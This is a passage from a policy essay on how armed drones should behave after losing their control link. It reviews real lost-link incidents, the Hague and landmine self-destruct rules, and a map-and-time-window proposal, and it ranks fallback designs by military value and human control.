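If the drone finishes an approved attack after losing its link, the operator has still chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack. An enemy who starts jamming after the drone has locked on gains nothing and also stops the operator from cancelling the attack. This endangers people who reach the target after the approval, and anyone nearby if the guidance locks onto the wrong object. The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed this behaviour but did not allow the drone to search for new targets.

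A drone that searches for new targets after losing its link keeps most of its military value, so the enemy has less reason to jam it. But the operator's only remaining control is the limits set before launch. Anyone in the search area who resembles a target is in danger, including the army's own soldiers.

The commander also does not control when such a drone starts choosing its own targets. An enemy jammer, a friendly jammer or a hill can block the link and trigger the change. A commander who wants software to select targets in a particular place could order that directly, but with this fallback the software takes over wherever the link fails.

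### When the fallback fails

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and a crewed American aircraft acted to bring it down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which cites a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and repeated attempts to regain control had failed before an F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out its engine. The Reaper's operator then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside.

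The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries. Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls the incident the first in which a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. None of these accounts explains why the Reaper did not circle or fly back to its base.

The cause is clearer for the Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington on 2 August 2010. FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010) reports that operators at a naval air station in Maryland lost contact with the helicopter about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base, but what the Navy called a "software anomaly" sent it more than 30 kilometres in the wrong direction and into the capital's restricted airspace. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* adds that the controllers had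 no contact with it for about 20 minutes and that it came within about 40 miles (64 kilometres) of Washington. Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed because nothing had triggered it.

The longest of these flights began on 31 January 2017 at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. A Shadow, an unarmed Army reconnaissance drone weighing about 200 kilograms, lost its link soon after its catapult launch. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reports that soldiers searched the area and that the Army concluded the drone had probably disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, about 1,000 kilometres away.

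Scharre told the newspaper that the Shadow's software could send it back to its launch point, and that this programming may have failed. He thought it was reasonable to assume the drone had kept flying in the direction it was last pointed. Radar data only partly fit this, because they show the drone flying east into New Mexico and then turning sharply north.

In a 2016 Predator crash, the fallback behaviour never started. The crew had lost both links and tried to restore them. According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, the command link came back, but the return link failed again about five seconds later. The crew thought both links were down and the Predator was flying its emergency route, but it was receiving their commands, with the throttle at idle, and it descended until it hit the ground. If a drone starts its fallback only when the command link fails, its crew can be flying it without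 knowing. Designers could make the drone respond to a lost return link too, but only if it can detect the loss, for instance because the ground station has stopped confirming that the video is arriving.

Investigators cannot always determine what went wrong after a link is lost. A Predator disappeared in September 2017 after losing its link, and U.S. Air Force investigators never found the wreckage or learned why the crew could not reconnect. Another Predator, carrying a Hellfire missile, lost contact in April 2009 and also failed to return to its base, according to the U.S. Air Force (2009). Searchers recovered the wreckage the next day.

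These cases can't show how often fallbacks fail, because only the failures make the news. Scharre says that losing a link is not unusual and that designers allow for it. But Fern and colleagues found, in a NASA paper on civil airspace, that lost-link procedures vary greatly between aircraft and missions, and that aircraft do not always follow them as their crews expect.

Neighbouring countries could at least receive a warning. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends that the United States and China create ways to signal that an operator has lost control of an uncrewed aircraft or ship, and consider zones closed to armed ones. With such a signal, Tajikistan might have known that the approaching Reaper was out of control. But in wartime few armies would let a drone broadcast its position over enemy territory, and CNAS accepts that governments may drop such measures in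 a crisis.

### Weapons that must become harmless

For more than a century, international law has required some weapons to become harmless after their users lose control of them. The 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss.

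The torpedo rule suggests that a drone that loses its lock has missed and should become harmless instead of looking for another target. The one-hour rule is less suitable for drones because a mine in a one-knot current drifts less than two kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about a minute.

The convention has been weak as law. It applies only in wars where every country fighting is a member. The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, but has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

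The land mine rules are more precise. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) is part of the convention under which governments are now discussing autonomous weapons. It sets limits for anti-personnel mines that are scattered by aircraft or artillery, or laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that permanently deactivates it by using up an essential part, such as a battery. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

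If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after a month, and up to 10 may still work after four months. If self-destruction fails on the full 10 per cent and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail on no more than 1 per cent of the remaining mines.

These deadlines are far too long for a drone, but the method suits drones well. The protocol sets a failure rate that testers can measure and requires two different mechanisms, neither of which needs a signal. A drone could similarly have a timer that switches off its fuze, and the fuze could also be designed to stop working when its battery runs out. Governments might find it harder to agree on strict rules for drones that attack vehicles. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible".

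### Maps and time windows

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey declares human approval of every attack effectively dead and proposes limits that a weapon can follow without a link. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and rate the risk in each. The rating would limit how much a weapon may do by itself in that cell for a set period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a weapon with a suitable safety certificate could attack a defined class of target without human approval. Near a hospital, only weapons with a higher certificate could do so, and others would need direct human control.

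The drone would carry the map and a clock. On one flight it might cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground, and its permissions would change at each boundary. When a time window closed, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

Lapsing by default is the best part of the proposal. If a permission needs renewal, a jammer can only make the weapon more cautious. The map also records who rated each cell and when, so investigators can find out whether an error lay in the rating, the certificate or the decision to use the weapon. But Carey doesn't explain what the most restrictive mode would be for a drone already in the air. It would still have fuel and a warhead, so somebody would have to choose one of the fallback behaviours for it.

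#### If the drone is wrong about its position

Carey points out that inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard motion sensors, keeps working under jamming. Its position estimate drifts, but engineers can measure how fast. He would bar a drone from acting alone in a cell if the drone's position is too uncertain for that cell.

This could rule out small cells. If a drone might be up to 500 metres from its calculated position, that position has to stay at least 500 metres inside the cell's edge to ensure that the drone hasn't left. With forbidden cells on every side, this leaves no usable area in a cell one kilometre square, and 16 of the 25 square kilometres in a cell five kilometres square.

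Spoofing is worse than drift because a drone that accepts a false position applies the rules for the wrong cell without registering any uncertainty. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring two independent positioning methods to agree before the drone may attack. One such method compares the camera picture with stored images of the ground. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia already uses this method to make its long-range drones less dependent on satellites.

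Stored routes do not always keep weapons out of a neighbouring country. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports a count by Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. Six of the drones fell in Estonia, and one hit a power station's chimney. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed the drones through Estonian airspace. Herem said possible causes include interference from Russian air defences and human or technical errors in setting the routes. A weapon that relies on a map with the wrong boundary could cross a border without any enemy interference.

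Herem noted that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in this period. If that means at least 2,000, the 39 recorded incursions are at most 2 per cent of them. The true share that strayed may be higher, because Estonian radar doesn't reliably detect low-flying drones and other drones strayed into other countries. A small share can still affect many people. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report that at least four stray drones led to shelter alerts in all three Baltic states on one night in November. One alert covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Nobody reported injuries.

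#### If the map is out of date

A map can also go out of date as people move. Carey accepts that getting the ratings right, and keeping them right as the battle moves, "is the real work".

Keeping the ratings current may take too much work. Suppose a headquarters covers an area of 20 by 20 kilometres with one-kilometre cells and renews each rating every two hours. That makes 4,800 ratings a day. At five minutes each, they take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts. Cells five kilometres square would need only two shifts, but a cell that size is much less likely to be free of civilians. Longer windows would also save work, but the ratings would rely on older information.

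Carey expects AI to become better than people at rating cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decisions. But officers who approve thousands of machine-drafted ratings could be "laundering" the machine's judgment, the same complaint he makes about operators who approve targets. The officers would have more time than an operator has during an attack, provided the headquarters limits how many ratings each officer handles.

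His precedents support less than he suggests. Armies have long used kill boxes, areas in which aircraft may attack for a set period without further coordination, but the crews normally still have to identify each target themselves. Kill boxes show that commanders can limit force by place and time, not that software can safely select the targets inside.

### Twenty seconds before impact

Suppose an operator approves an attack on an army truck parked at a crossroads, and the drone flies towards it at 100 kilometres an hour. The link drops 20 seconds before impact, when the drone is about 560 metres away. Ten seconds later, a bus stops beside the truck. With a working link, the operator would have had ten seconds to notice the bus and steer the drone away.

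| Fallback behaviour | What happens to the truck | What happens to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | It escapes | It is safe |
| Land | It escapes | It is safe, but an armed drone lies about 500 metres away |
| Circle and wait | It escapes for now | It is safe for now, and the operator may see it if the link returns |
| Disarm | The drone may hit it without exploding | It may suffer an impact but no explosion |
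| Self-destruct at once | It escapes | It is safe, but the blast endangers anyone below the drone |
| Finish the approved attack | The drone probably destroys it | Passengers probably die |
| Finish, but search if the lock fails | The drone probably destroys it, unless the bus hides it | Passengers probably die, or the bus becomes the new target |
| Follow a map and time window | The drone attacks if the map allows it | The map is now wrong, so passengers probably die |

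Circling saves the bus but doesn't prevent another loss of control. If a hill or a fixed jammer caused the first loss, the drone will lose its link at the same place on the next approach. The operator will see the crossroads again, then have no control for another 20 seconds. At the rate assumed earlier, one civilian vehicle every 30 minutes on average, the chance of one appearing in those 20 seconds is about 1 per cent.

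Letting the drone finish its attack would be better if it also had to break off when its software detects a bus near the target. Ten seconds from impact, the drone is about 280 metres away, close enough for Ukrainian recognition software to work. Mistaking a lorry for a bus would only call off a strike, which is less serious than the deaths caused when software selecting targets mistakes a bus for a lorry. The enemy could exploit the rule by parking empty buses beside its lorries, and the software could still fail to detect a bus that is there.

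Timing also matters, because if the bus had arrived a second before impact, neither the software nor an operator with a perfect link could have done much.

### Ranking the designs

The hit rates in the table below come from the earlier invented example comparing guidance with target selection. In that example, the link usually holds near the front, but far behind the front it usually fails before anyone has approved a target.

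The ranks are judgments about one-way attack drones over enemy territory, and they assume that the fallback works. A 1 for cost marks the cheapest design, and a 1 for control marks the design that gives people the most say over what the drone attacks. Drones designed to finish approved attacks fly home if they lose the link before approval.

| Design | Hits near the front | Hits far behind it | Military cost | Control kept |
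|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, then fly home | 30 or more | 2.5 or more | 5 | 1 |
| Fly home at once | 30 | 2.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Disarm or self-destruct | 30 | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Land | 30 | 2.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Finish an approved attack unless civilians appear | Just under 45 | Just under 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Finish an approved attack | 45 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Finish, or search within a map and time window | 45 to 48.5 | 5 to 36.5 | 2 | 7 |
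| Finish, or search until the fuel runs out | 48.5 | 36.5 | 1 | 8 |

On both counts, circling is better than flying home at once, disarming or landing, as long as the drone has fuel to spare and nobody shoots it down while it waits. The other three options are mainly useful as the next step if the link doesn't come back.

Near the front, an army can largely avoid the tradeoff between military value and control. Drones that lose their link can finish approved attacks unless civilians appear, and otherwise circle and fly home. If the army doesn't let them search, it loses about 3.5 of 48.5 hits, or 7 per cent. A cheap drone without enough battery to return can disarm instead.

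Fixed sites far behind the front are also fairly easy cases, although the table doesn't cover them. A person approves the refinery or depot before launch, so the drone can continue without a link and without selecting a target itself, but the operator can no longer recall it. The main danger is that the drone strays. Designers could reduce this danger by keeping the warhead unarmed until the camera image matches the area around the target. Some drones would then reach the target and fail to explode, but one that hit a building in the wrong country would probably do much less damage.

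Reusable aircraft such as the Reaper should circle and return with their weapons locked, because the aircraft is usually worth far more than the missed strike. The 2009 shootdown is a reason to test that behaviour thoroughly and to keep a second way of stopping the aircraft.

The case for letting software carry on alone is strongest for interceptors. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports on a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception and has worked against Shaheds in combat. The targets have no crew, and a map of the sky is easier to keep accurate than a map of a town because a government can ban civilian flights, as Ukraine did in February 2022. The remaining risks are friendly aircraft, falling debris and interceptors that stray. Livingstone reports that Russian spoofing has pushed some interceptors into NATO airspace. An interceptor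 that finds no target within a few minutes should therefore destroy itself over open ground or the sea.

None of these designs solves the problem of mobile launchers far behind the front. Refusing to search there reduces hits from 36.5 to 5, or by 86 per cent. Maps and time windows could recover some of those hits in a desert or an empty training area, where few civilians are likely to turn up during the flight. They would recover far fewer in a populated region, where launcher crews can hide among ordinary traffic and a rating may be out of date before the drone arrives.
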